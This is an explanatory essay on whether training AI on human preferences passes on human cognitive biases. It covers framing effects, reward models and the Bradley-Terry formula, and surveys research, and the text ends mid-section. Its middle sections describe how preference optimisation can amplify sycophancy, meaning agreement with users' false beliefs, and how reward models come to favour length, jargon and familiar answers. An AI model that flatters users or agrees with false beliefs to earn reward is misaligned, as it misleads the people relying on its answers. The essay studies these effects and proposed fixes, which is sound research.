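# Whether aligning AI with human preferences imports human cognitive biases

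## The two questions, and how human judgement enters an AI system

AI alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with what people want or value. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers mostly rely on human judgement. They train systems on text people wrote, answers people approved, and choices people made between answers. But human judgement goes wrong in regular, well-studied ways. This raises two questions, which a single medical decision illustrates.

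A doctor can tell a patient with serious heart disease that 90% of patients are alive five years after surgery, or that 10% are dead. Both statements report the same outcome, but people tend to react to them differently. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports an experiment in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation therapy. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying.

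Suppose a developer trains an AI system on thousands of choices like these. The system may come to treat "90% survival" as a better reason to operate than "10% mortality", and its advice will then change with the wording. So the first question is whether fitting an AI system's values and model of the world to people's also gives it their reasoning errors.

Now suppose the system has no such fault. The patient reads a leaflet with the 10% figure, is frightened, and tells the system to cancel the operation, which the system estimates is the better choice. The second question is whether an AI should do what people say they want when the result may be bad for them. Complying here would be deference, which means doing what a person asks even when the AI estimates that something else would be better for them. Answering one question does not settle the other, since an AI free of every human bias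 would still have to decide whether to cancel the operation.

### What makes a bias a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning. "Systematic" means the errors go in the same direction across people or occasions, so averaging many judgements does not remove them. People tend to leave the standard unsaid, but without one, a difference between two choices cannot be called a mistake.

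The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, whose experiments made the framing effect famous, held the usual view that rational preferences should not reverse when only the description changes. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects this as a general rule. He points out that the patient in the surgery example needs to know whether survival is higher with surgery or without it, and neither sentence contains that comparison. The doctor's choice of words can supply it. In experiments he cites, 80 to 94% of participants chose the survival wording when fewer patients survived without surgery, and they chose it less often when more did. A patient who takes "90% alive" as an implicit recommendation may therefore be interpreting the doctor correctly.

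Gigerenzer also reports a review of 40 framing studies, most of them about hypothetical choices. The review found a framing effect for consent to surgery, but no evidence of one for medication or immunisation, or in real decisions. His argument is strongest when an informed speaker chose the words and weaker when an experimenter assigned them at random, although the reader usually cannot tell which happened. Anyone who wants to remove framing effects from an AI system first has to decide how far to accept this argument.

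### Three meanings of "what a person wants"

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. In the simplest method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, one option counts as at least as good as another if the person ever chooses it when both are available. A considered preference is what the person would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which the Encyclopedia quotes, also requires a calm mood and no reasoning errors.

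A person's words, choices and considered preferences can all differ. Imagine a woman with a slow-growing tumour, whose doctors offer her surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. She tells them she wants the operation, because she wants the tumour out of her body. At home she reads that some patients die in surgery, lets two dates for the operation pass, and books radiotherapy. If she had gone through the figures for all three options and thought about how she hopes to spend the next few years, she would have asked for monitoring, since either treatment would extend her life only slightly and require months of travel. An assistant that follows her words calls the surgeon, while one that learns from her bookings arranges more radiotherapy. An assistant that aims at her considered preference suggests monitoring, but it has to guess, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that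 there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences.

### The stages of training

A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. It learns from an enormous body of human writing, which reflects the writers' judgement, including their beliefs, ways of arguing and mistakes. Developers add their own judgement when they decide which text to filter out.

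The next stage is instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good answers. People write or approve those answers, and in doing so they decide how long a good answer is, how confident it sounds, and when it should include a warning.

Preference training comes next. In its standard form, described in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model produces two answers to the same request and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Raters work quickly, often on material that is hard to check, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that the limits of human thinking under time pressure contribute to errors of judgement that then become part of the system. Some experiments compare base models with finished ones without separating instruction tuning from preference training, and the term "alignment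 tuning" covers both.

Raters cannot score every answer that a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' choices to score new answers. In the last step, optimisation, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This step does not need raters, though developers can collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes. Any skew in the reward model now affects the score of every answer. This is one proposed explanation of how raters' mild liking for agreement could lead to sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or sound judgement.

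People also audit the finished system and oversee its use. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement is critical at every stage, and that researchers have studied its cognitive and social properties remarkably little.

### How comparisons become a score

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking things from pairwise contests. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives each item a hidden positive strength *p*, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

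$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, this becomes the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Say answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a rater prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give about 73%, because only the difference matters.

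To fit a reward model, the developer reverses the calculation, starting with the raters' choices and finding the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to our heart patient that give identical facts, one worded as 90% survival and the other as 10% mortality, and 73 pick the survival wording. The best-fitting scores are then about one point apart. A real reward model learns from a great many comparisons, which tend to average out a quirk that appears in a single request but not a preference for comforting wording that recurs across requests.

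This formula treats disagreement among raters as noise around a true strength. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a wider family of such formulas as models of "noisily rational" choice, in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. They object that people also depart from the best choice systematically, through effects such as framing and loss aversion. In the surgery comparison, the formula cannot show whether the extra point reflects a bias, a reasonable taste for tact, or a recommendation that raters inferred from the wording.

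Some training rewards do not depend on a rater's taste. For mathematics and programming, software can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests, although people still choose the problems and define what counts as passing. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) describes another method, constitutional AI, in which a second language model replaces the rater and judges which answer is better, guided by a "constitution" of written principles. This ties training to a document that anyone can read and dispute, whereas raters may never write down their reasons. But people write the document, and the model that applies it learned from human text, so human judgement still enters indirectly.

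### Predicting an error and committing one

A base model predicts what people write, including their mistakes. If a frightened man in a story reads that 10% of patients die, a good continuation may well have him refuse the operation. The model has then correctly predicted a human error, if the refusal is an error. It makes the error itself only if its own recommendation changes when the same facts are worded differently.

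A model's predictions of people's choices and its own conduct need separate tests. To test prediction, a researcher asks the model how a hundred patients would choose after reading each leaflet and compares the forecast with what real patients do. To test conduct, the researcher asks the model for advice on the same decision in separate conversations, with one wording in each, and compares the answers. A system could do well on both tests, accurately forecasting how the wording changes patients' choices while giving the same advice under both wordings.

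Several teams have tested models' own choices and advice. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used six models from 2024 and 2025, all set to answer without reasoning first. Each model chose between keeping a guaranteed third of what was at risk and gambling on keeping all or none of it. Given only the short scenario, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses than when it described gains.

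*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for advice on health, money, careers and legal claims. Restating a probability as a loss changed the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain"; the recommendation switched between yes and no in 0.63%.

Results differ by task as well as by model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models simple money gambles. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, were insensitive to whether the gambles were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to the wording, more so than the 360 people who faced the same gambles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the insensitive models, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues its advice changed category in about a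 third of cases, so a model that is steady on gambles with stated payoffs may not be steady when it gives advice. By Tversky and Kahneman's standard, these swings are errors. That standard doesn't identify where the errors came from, and a swing larger than the human one is hard to explain as simple copying.

### Errors of belief and errors of valuing

A person can choose badly because they are wrong about what will happen or because they are wrong about what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between preferences that change because beliefs change and preferences that change because valuations do. Someone buys fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities, and stops buying it when they no longer believe this, though they still want healthy teeth. Someone else tires of one mustard and comes to like another without learning anything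 new about mustard.

A patient who thinks that half of all patients die in an operation, when one in ten does, makes an error of belief. An adviser can correct it by giving the right figure, without trying to change the patient's values. Errors of valuing are harder to identify. Another patient might know all the figures and still refuse the operation because next month's pain matters more to them than five more years of life. John Rawls held that rationality requires equal concern for every part of one's life, which would make this refusal a mistake. Others, drawing on Derek Parfit, answer that a person is a chain of overlapping selves, and that discounting the wishes of a distant later self may be as reasonable as discounting a stranger's. An AI that overrules this patient takes a side in that dispute, which more medical data would not settle.

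The framing effect can be explained as a change in how people value outcomes or in what they believe. In prospect theory, the best-known account of risky choice, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, so a new wording changes how much an outcome seems worth. For Gigerenzer, the wording changes what the listener believes about the alternative to surgery. A developer who accepts the prospect-theory account would need to correct a valuation, while on Gigerenzer's account it may be enough to state the missing figure.

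### From Wiener to current work

The worry that machines will pursue the wrong purpose is older than the methods above. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later said, in a remark quoted by Quanta Magazine, that a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are together enough for catastrophe. Both warnings concern the gap between what people want and what the machine pursues. Recent work looks more closely at the preferences themselves. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive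 Science of AI Alignment*, write that the distortions psychologists have found in human choice, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, "contaminate the human feedback" behind today's systems, and they ask what that feedback measures.

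## The case that fitting AI to human judgement copies and amplifies human error

Preference training treats raters' choices as evidence of what people want. Critics argue that these choices also reflect people's mistakes, and that the choices alone don't show which is which. An AI fitted to them would at best repeat the mistakes. Because training then pushes the AI towards whatever scores highest, it could also make those mistakes more often than the raters did.

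### Observed behaviour and stated principles

The broadest version of this argument comes from statistics. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) distinguish empirical alignment, which fits a system to observed human behaviour such as raters' choices, from prescriptive alignment, which fits it to principles that people have stated in advance. Developers can do either one before or after they release a system. Rodemann and colleagues oppose only empirical alignment before release, which includes standard preference training. Errors that enter at that point mix with everything else the model learns and are hard to find, whereas a later adjustment is a separate step that others can inspect.

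Collecting more data reduces sampling error, which depends on which raters happen to be chosen. If opinion on two answers is evenly split, the typical sampling error is about 5 percentage points with 100 raters and half a point with 10,000. But Rodemann and colleagues list many errors that stay the same size however large the sample grows. The raters may come from a different population than the users. People who decline to take part may differ from those who accept, and those who accept may tend to agree with whatever they read or to pick the option that comes first. If the tendency to pick the first option adds five points to its share among 100 raters, it will still add five points among 10,000, and the larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

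Statisticians have remedies for many of these problems. For example, a developer who knows that raters favour answers in a certain position can shuffle the order. But each remedy depends on an assumption about people that does not come from their choices, and the paper counts such assumptions as prescriptive elements. It also describes a problem that shuffling cannot fix. Raters have usually read AI answers before, and those answers may have shaped their idea of a good one, so the preferences that developers are trying to match can change in response to the AI system itself.

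Rodemann and colleagues' clearest example of people falling short of their own principles involves transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. The practical argument for the rule is that a person who preferred x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a little for each swap and finish with the item they started with and less money. Yet in a series of experiments the paper cites, people who fully accepted the rule still often chose in cycles, especially when they had many options and the situation kept changing. Rodemann and colleagues interpret these cycles as people losing track. An AI that imitated these choices would copy the confusion and would not serve people's underlying interests.

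One alternative is to build the rule into the questioning. Suppose a patient prefers surgery to radiotherapy, and radiotherapy to monitoring. A program that assumes transitivity records that the patient prefers surgery to monitoring without asking about that pair, so no cycle can appear. But if one of the first two answers was a mistake, asking the third question might have exposed it. The program instead treats a conclusion based on that mistake as settled.

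Standard preference training would not reproduce a cycle either. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If raters had those preferences by equal margins, the best-fitting scores would all be the same. So the experiments on transitivity are good evidence that choices can conflict with principles people hold, but a reward model can copy only the errors that push raters' choices in a consistent direction.

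### A test on generated text

Rodemann and colleagues support their argument with earlier experiments on decoding strategies, some of them by members of the same group. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and a decoding strategy is the rule for picking one. The experiments compared two strategies, contrastive search and DoubleExp, on one model, GPT2-XL from 2019. A developer would choose a different strategy depending on which of two measures they used. MAUVE, an empirical measure, scores how closely the output resembles a sample of human writing, while QText, a prescriptive measure, rewards text that follows coherently from its opening and does not repeat itself.

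| | Contrastive search | DoubleExp |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human text (MAUVE) | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Coherence and variety (QText) | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Human evaluators on coherence | 66% | 34% |
| Human evaluators on fluency | 59% | 41% |

The evaluators sided with the prescriptive measure. Ties made up 36% of their judgements on coherence and 62% of those on fluency, and their percentages count each tie as half a vote for each side.

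This result shows that text that statistically resembles human writing may not be the text people like best. It gives weaker support to the wider argument that fitting AI to human judgement copies and amplifies human error, because the final judges were people comparing two texts, which is what raters do in preference training. A developer could reasonably take the result as a reason to train on raters' choices rather than to imitate human text. QText also isn't based purely on principle, because its coherence score comes from a second language model, which learned from human text.

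### Human examples as a ceiling

Human judgement may also hold a system back. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly from records of human play, was weaker than its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Rodemann and colleagues add a similar case from chess, in which researchers extracted move sequences beyond human skill from a system trained without human guidance. They infer that any alignment with people may pull a system's concepts towards human ones and away from ideas that no person has had. They think this could justify giving up alignment for systems meant only for scientific discovery, but they do not recommend doing so in general because they think it would risk losing control of AI.

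AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because the rules of Go determine who has won. When it tried a move that no expert would play, the result of the game showed whether the move had helped. A system that advises patients has no comparable rule for judging its advice. Human data does limit how well a system can perform where something other than human opinion can correct it, but elsewhere, removing that data would also remove the system's goal.

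### Alignment as a channel for bias

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that the training meant to fit models to human preferences "may itself be an instrument" that spreads bias. Their commentary covers social prejudice as well as errors of reasoning, and its main evidence is a gap between models' descriptions of groups and their decisions about individuals. When asked directly, a model describes African Americans in positive terms. But when given the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, several widely used models were more likely to assign the speaker of African American English to a low-status job, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death. According to the commentary, alignment training reduces the open bias but appears to leave the hidden bias untouched, much as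 people who sincerely reject a prejudice can still act on it.

This finding is worrying, partly because a model that answers a direct question correctly will pass a simple audit. But the training it describes hides a bias rather than introducing one. According to the commentary itself, the hidden associations were already in the text that models learn from before any rater sees an answer.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that models do more than mirror people. In the studies they review, models' biases are typically larger than those of the people who produced the data, and some have no obvious human source. For instance, models favour text written by other models and can develop preferences between groups that researchers have just invented. These findings make the problem look more serious, but they also suggest that copying explains less of it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers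 to release versions of their models from each stage of training so that outsiders can measure how much each stage contributes. Until developers do so, the commentary's claim about alignment remains a hypothesis that needs a mechanism.

### How optimisation magnifies a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe a mechanism for one error, sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message conveys. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Muscle cannot turn into fat, so an answer either agrees with the user or corrects them.

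Call the model before optimisation the starting model. It is usually one that has already been through instruction tuning. For a request *x*, it gives each possible answer *y* a probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and the reward model gives that answer a score $r(x,y)$. Optimisation looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that earn a high average score without moving too far from the old ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

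Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. When it is small, moving away from the starting model is expensive and little changes. When it is large, the score dominates. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

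*Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula treats optimisation as reweighting the answers the starting model could already give. It multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score, so it adds no new answers.

Now let $g$ be 1 when an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 when it corrects it, so that the average of $g$ is the rate of agreement. The paper's first theorem gives the change in that rate:

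$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than its other answers. The theorem holds for any behaviour, so $g$ could instead mark answers that use bullet points or mention a doctor.

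When $\beta$ is small, the weight $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the condition becomes simpler. If *p* is the starting rate of agreement, the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, then, agreement rises if the reward model likes agreeing answers better on average.

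### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The next step is to trace the gap back to the raters. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, says nothing directly about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. The informative comparisons are mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. For each mixed pair, take the probability *P* that a rater picks the agreeing answer and turn it into log-odds. The average is what Shapira and colleagues call the mixed-pair bias statistic:

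$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If raters' choices fit that model and the developer has unlimited data, averaging over all mixed pairs gives $B = \Delta$, so the reward model learns a gap equal to the raters' average tilt.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about muscle and fat half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time for every mixed pair. The odds of their choosing agreement are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so $B = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Every agreeing answer then scores 0.41 more than every correcting one, so optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 1, by $e^{0.41\beta}$, or $1.5^\beta$.

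- At strength 1 the odds become 1.5, and the model agrees 60% of the time.
- At strength 2 they become 2.25, and it agrees 69% of the time.
- At strength 5 they become about 7.6, and it agrees 88% of the time.

In this example, the model copies the raters at strength 1, agreeing exactly as often as they prefer agreement. At any higher strength, it amplifies their preference. This happens even if no rater strongly prefers agreement, because the optimiser repeatedly acts on a small difference in score in the same direction.

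Because the statistic averages log-odds, which become very large for lopsided choices, a few emphatic rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Raters still pick agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09, so very weak optimisation makes the model slightly less sycophantic. Stronger optimisation soon reverses this, because it discards the few terrible answers and leaves the ones that raters mildly prefer. By strength 1, the rate of agreement has risen from 50% to about 57%. The paper also gives an opposite example, in which rare but excellent corrections win as the strength increases. So neither a count of raters' choices nor the average log-odds always predicts what strong optimisation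 will do.

Real choices also fit the Bradley-Terry model imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that the raters' tilt still produces a positive gap if the tilt is large enough relative to the reward model's error. For example, if every choice probability lies between 20% and 80% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, the gap is at most 0.125 smaller than the tilt. A tilt of 0.41 would then produce a gap of at least 0.28.

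Raters may prefer a false answer that agrees with the user because agreement feels supportive, even to a rater who does not share the belief. The paper cites earlier work which found that, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A rater may also share the user's misconception, in which case the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. The researchers conjecture this but have not tested it.

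### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from existing sets. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply and asked whether it was sure. For each request, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three publicly available reward models then scored the answers.

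The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the requests. This share was similar across the three models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a reply.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N gives stronger optimisation without further training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on requests where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

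These results support the step from reward to behaviour better than the step from raters to reward. The experiment did not measure raters' choices on the same requests, so it cannot show that raters caused the gap. Style may also explain part of the gap. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident answers, and a reward model might score such answers higher whether or not they agree with the user. The reward models had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

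By the same figures, the correction earned the higher reward on most requests, and on those optimisation made the model more truthful. Optimisation amplifies whatever raters reward, including accuracy. The case against fitting AI to human judgement is therefore strongest for questions on which raters tend to prefer the wrong answer, and an average over all questions can hide these.

If the gap is the cause, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief by

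$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. In the muscle example this comes to 0.41 at every strength, which cancels the raters' tilt and keeps agreement at 50%. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to stop sycophancy from rising, this one changes the optimised model least.

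Despite the proof, the penalty is not easy to apply. During training, the developer has to know that the user's belief is false and reliably detect agreement, which may be implicit or a matter of emphasis. The penalty also only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so a model that agreed with half of them before optimisation would still agree with half afterwards. The paper does not test its formula in training, although earlier researchers reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal in best-of-N selection. It presents its results as support for replacing raters with written rules or supervision by other models.

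### What else raters reward

Tendencies other than agreement could also pass through this mechanism. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two among the common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a less polished right one. It doesn't report how often either occurs.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of two answers was laid out as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to change a single feature and asked models to judge the pairs. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%.

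Some of this exaggeration cannot come from human preferences. The researchers also asked people to judge the rewritten pairs, which covered length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over these five features, people's choices correlated weakly and negatively with the feature (−0.12), while the reward model's correlated clearly and positively (+0.36). People did prefer lists, which the models also favoured. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people more than half the time. A likely explanation is that jargon often appears in answers that people choose for other reasons, and the reward model learns to treat it as a sign of quality. Such an error originates in human data even though the raters did not misjudge the answers, so asking them to judge more carefully might not remove it.

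Raters also seem to prefer familiar answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major reason chatbots give such similar answers to open-ended requests. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even among equally correct answers, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove the effect.

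Under the reweighting formula, if the reward includes a bonus proportional to the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, optimisation raises that probability to a power greater than one, and common answers crowd out rare ones. If two equally good openings to a story start at 60% and 40%, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 69% and 31%. The fifth power gives 88% and 12%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which, after preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in one test set produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. Those questions are factual, so a single meaning may be just what a user needs, but the loss is clearer for stories and ideas.

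Some distortions come from what raters believe about the AI. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. A rater who overestimates the car's driving will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may lead the car to drive off the cliff.

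To test whether beliefs change choices, the researchers showed people 15 pairs of simulated driving videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, a second had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched neither. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

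A person who prefers caution after watching a car crash is reasoning well, but a developer makes an error by using a formula that treats this choice as a lasting taste for slow driving. In a simulated grid world, Dandekar and colleagues found that training usually worked best when the simulated rater's belief about the agent was close to the truth. For an agent that made no random moves, the average return was 7.9 when the rater knew this and 3.5 when the rater assumed that half its moves were random.

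Other proposed distortions are still hypotheses. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) suggests that raters may neglect long-term consequences, and recommends that developers correct for such biases during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may change which answers raters reward. If many raters work under the same strain, their choices could shift in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the shift. Their paper describes how to look for this effect but does not report finding it.

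### Where the mechanism stops

How often the starting model agrees with the user limits how much optimisation can amplify that agreement. In the formula for weak optimisation, the change in agreement is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing. This product is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and almost zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification.

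That holds for moderate optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief once in a thousand answers and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, as before. At strength 5 the model still agrees in under 1% of answers, but at strength 20 it agrees in 77%, because the odds multiply with each unit of strength. Only a starting probability of zero would protect a model at every strength. These figures assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and actual training has neither. Still, they suggest that the danger is greatest for questions on which the model is unsure, and those may well be the questions raters find hardest to judge.

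When software checks an answer, as it can in mathematics and programming, the reward does not depend on raters' tastes, including any preference for an agreeable tone. Rodemann and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers used such rule-based rewards. When such a reward favours wrong answers, the cause, according to Shapira and colleagues, is a badly specified check, which a developer can find and repair without asking what raters like. A chatbot that also goes through ordinary preference training can still learn from it to favour agreement. Software also cannot check the answers to many requests. A program can compare the survival figures in an answer to the heart patient with hospital records, but it cannot test whether the patient should accept the operation.

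## The case that AI should reason in ways people share

When no program can check an AI's advice, users have to judge the reasoning behind it. Some researchers conclude that an AI should reason in ways its users already do. They welcome some model convergence, which means making an AI's own beliefs, concepts and ways of reasoning match those of people. Others doubt that convergence would do much harm, because they think many human biases are useful.

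### Reasoning that a user can recognise

*Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a physician whose hospital requires an AI to decide which dying patient receives a kidney. One system decides as the physician would when calm and rested. Another makes similar decisions by a method the physician understands but finds foreign. If the two are about equally accurate, Keswani and colleagues expect many people to prefer the first. They claim that some people, organisations and governments may trust only that kind of system to act for them when the stakes are high, but not that it is always better.

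Proponents argue that a doctor who relies on an AI needs to anticipate where it will fail, which requires an explanation the doctor can follow. Yet researchers have tested whether people understand the explanations from fewer than 1% of explanation methods, and in those tests even experts often misread them. Reasoning that resembles the user's own should be easier to follow. Nobody has tested this directly, but there is indirect evidence. For example, dermatologists trusted a melanoma diagnosis system more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. This shows greater trust rather than better understanding, though, and doctors may also trust a system that shares their blind spots.

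To find out whether people want such systems, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States, excluding eight who finished unusually fast or slowly. They described three kinds of AI. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign". The third also explained them accurately, and its reasoning mirrored "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". The researchers told participants that all three were equally accurate, and 86.6% could imagine situations in which they would prefer the third.

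Participants then chose a system for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority picked human-like reasoning for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. They leaned towards machine-like reasoning for fixing software, comparing investment risks and spotting card fraud.

The descriptions probably favored the human-like system, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more positive words than "foreign". The survey also left out the hardest case, in which the unfamiliar system is more accurate. Other answers suggest that people do not want an AI to copy their reasoning in full. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI, once for low-stakes decisions and once for high-stakes ones. The rating for deciding as the participant would was 0.37 points higher when the stakes were high, and the rating for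 correcting the participant's systematic errors was 0.76 points higher.

Keswani and colleagues accept this, and say that an AI should match the reasoning its user endorses. They give the example of a hiring manager who says that educational diversity matters but keeps choosing candidates from elite universities. The system would show the manager this conflict and ask whether to change its model or the decision. That could stop the AI from learning a habit that the manager rejects once it is pointed out. The AI would still learn a mistaken belief that the manager holds even after looking at the evidence.

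### Learning a person's decision rule

To reason like its user, a system must first learn how the user reasons. Many earlier systems modelled people as giving each factor a fixed weight and adding up the results. But when researchers interviewed people about who should receive a kidney, some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted the factors in each patient's favour. These are heuristics, which Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier define as strategies that ignore some of the information to decide faster, with less effort or more accurately.

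Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learn such rules from choices between pairs of patients. Their model has two steps. It first converts each fact about a patient into a contribution to the choice, using a separate curve for each kind of fact. It then adds up the contributions and compares the totals:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\right)$$

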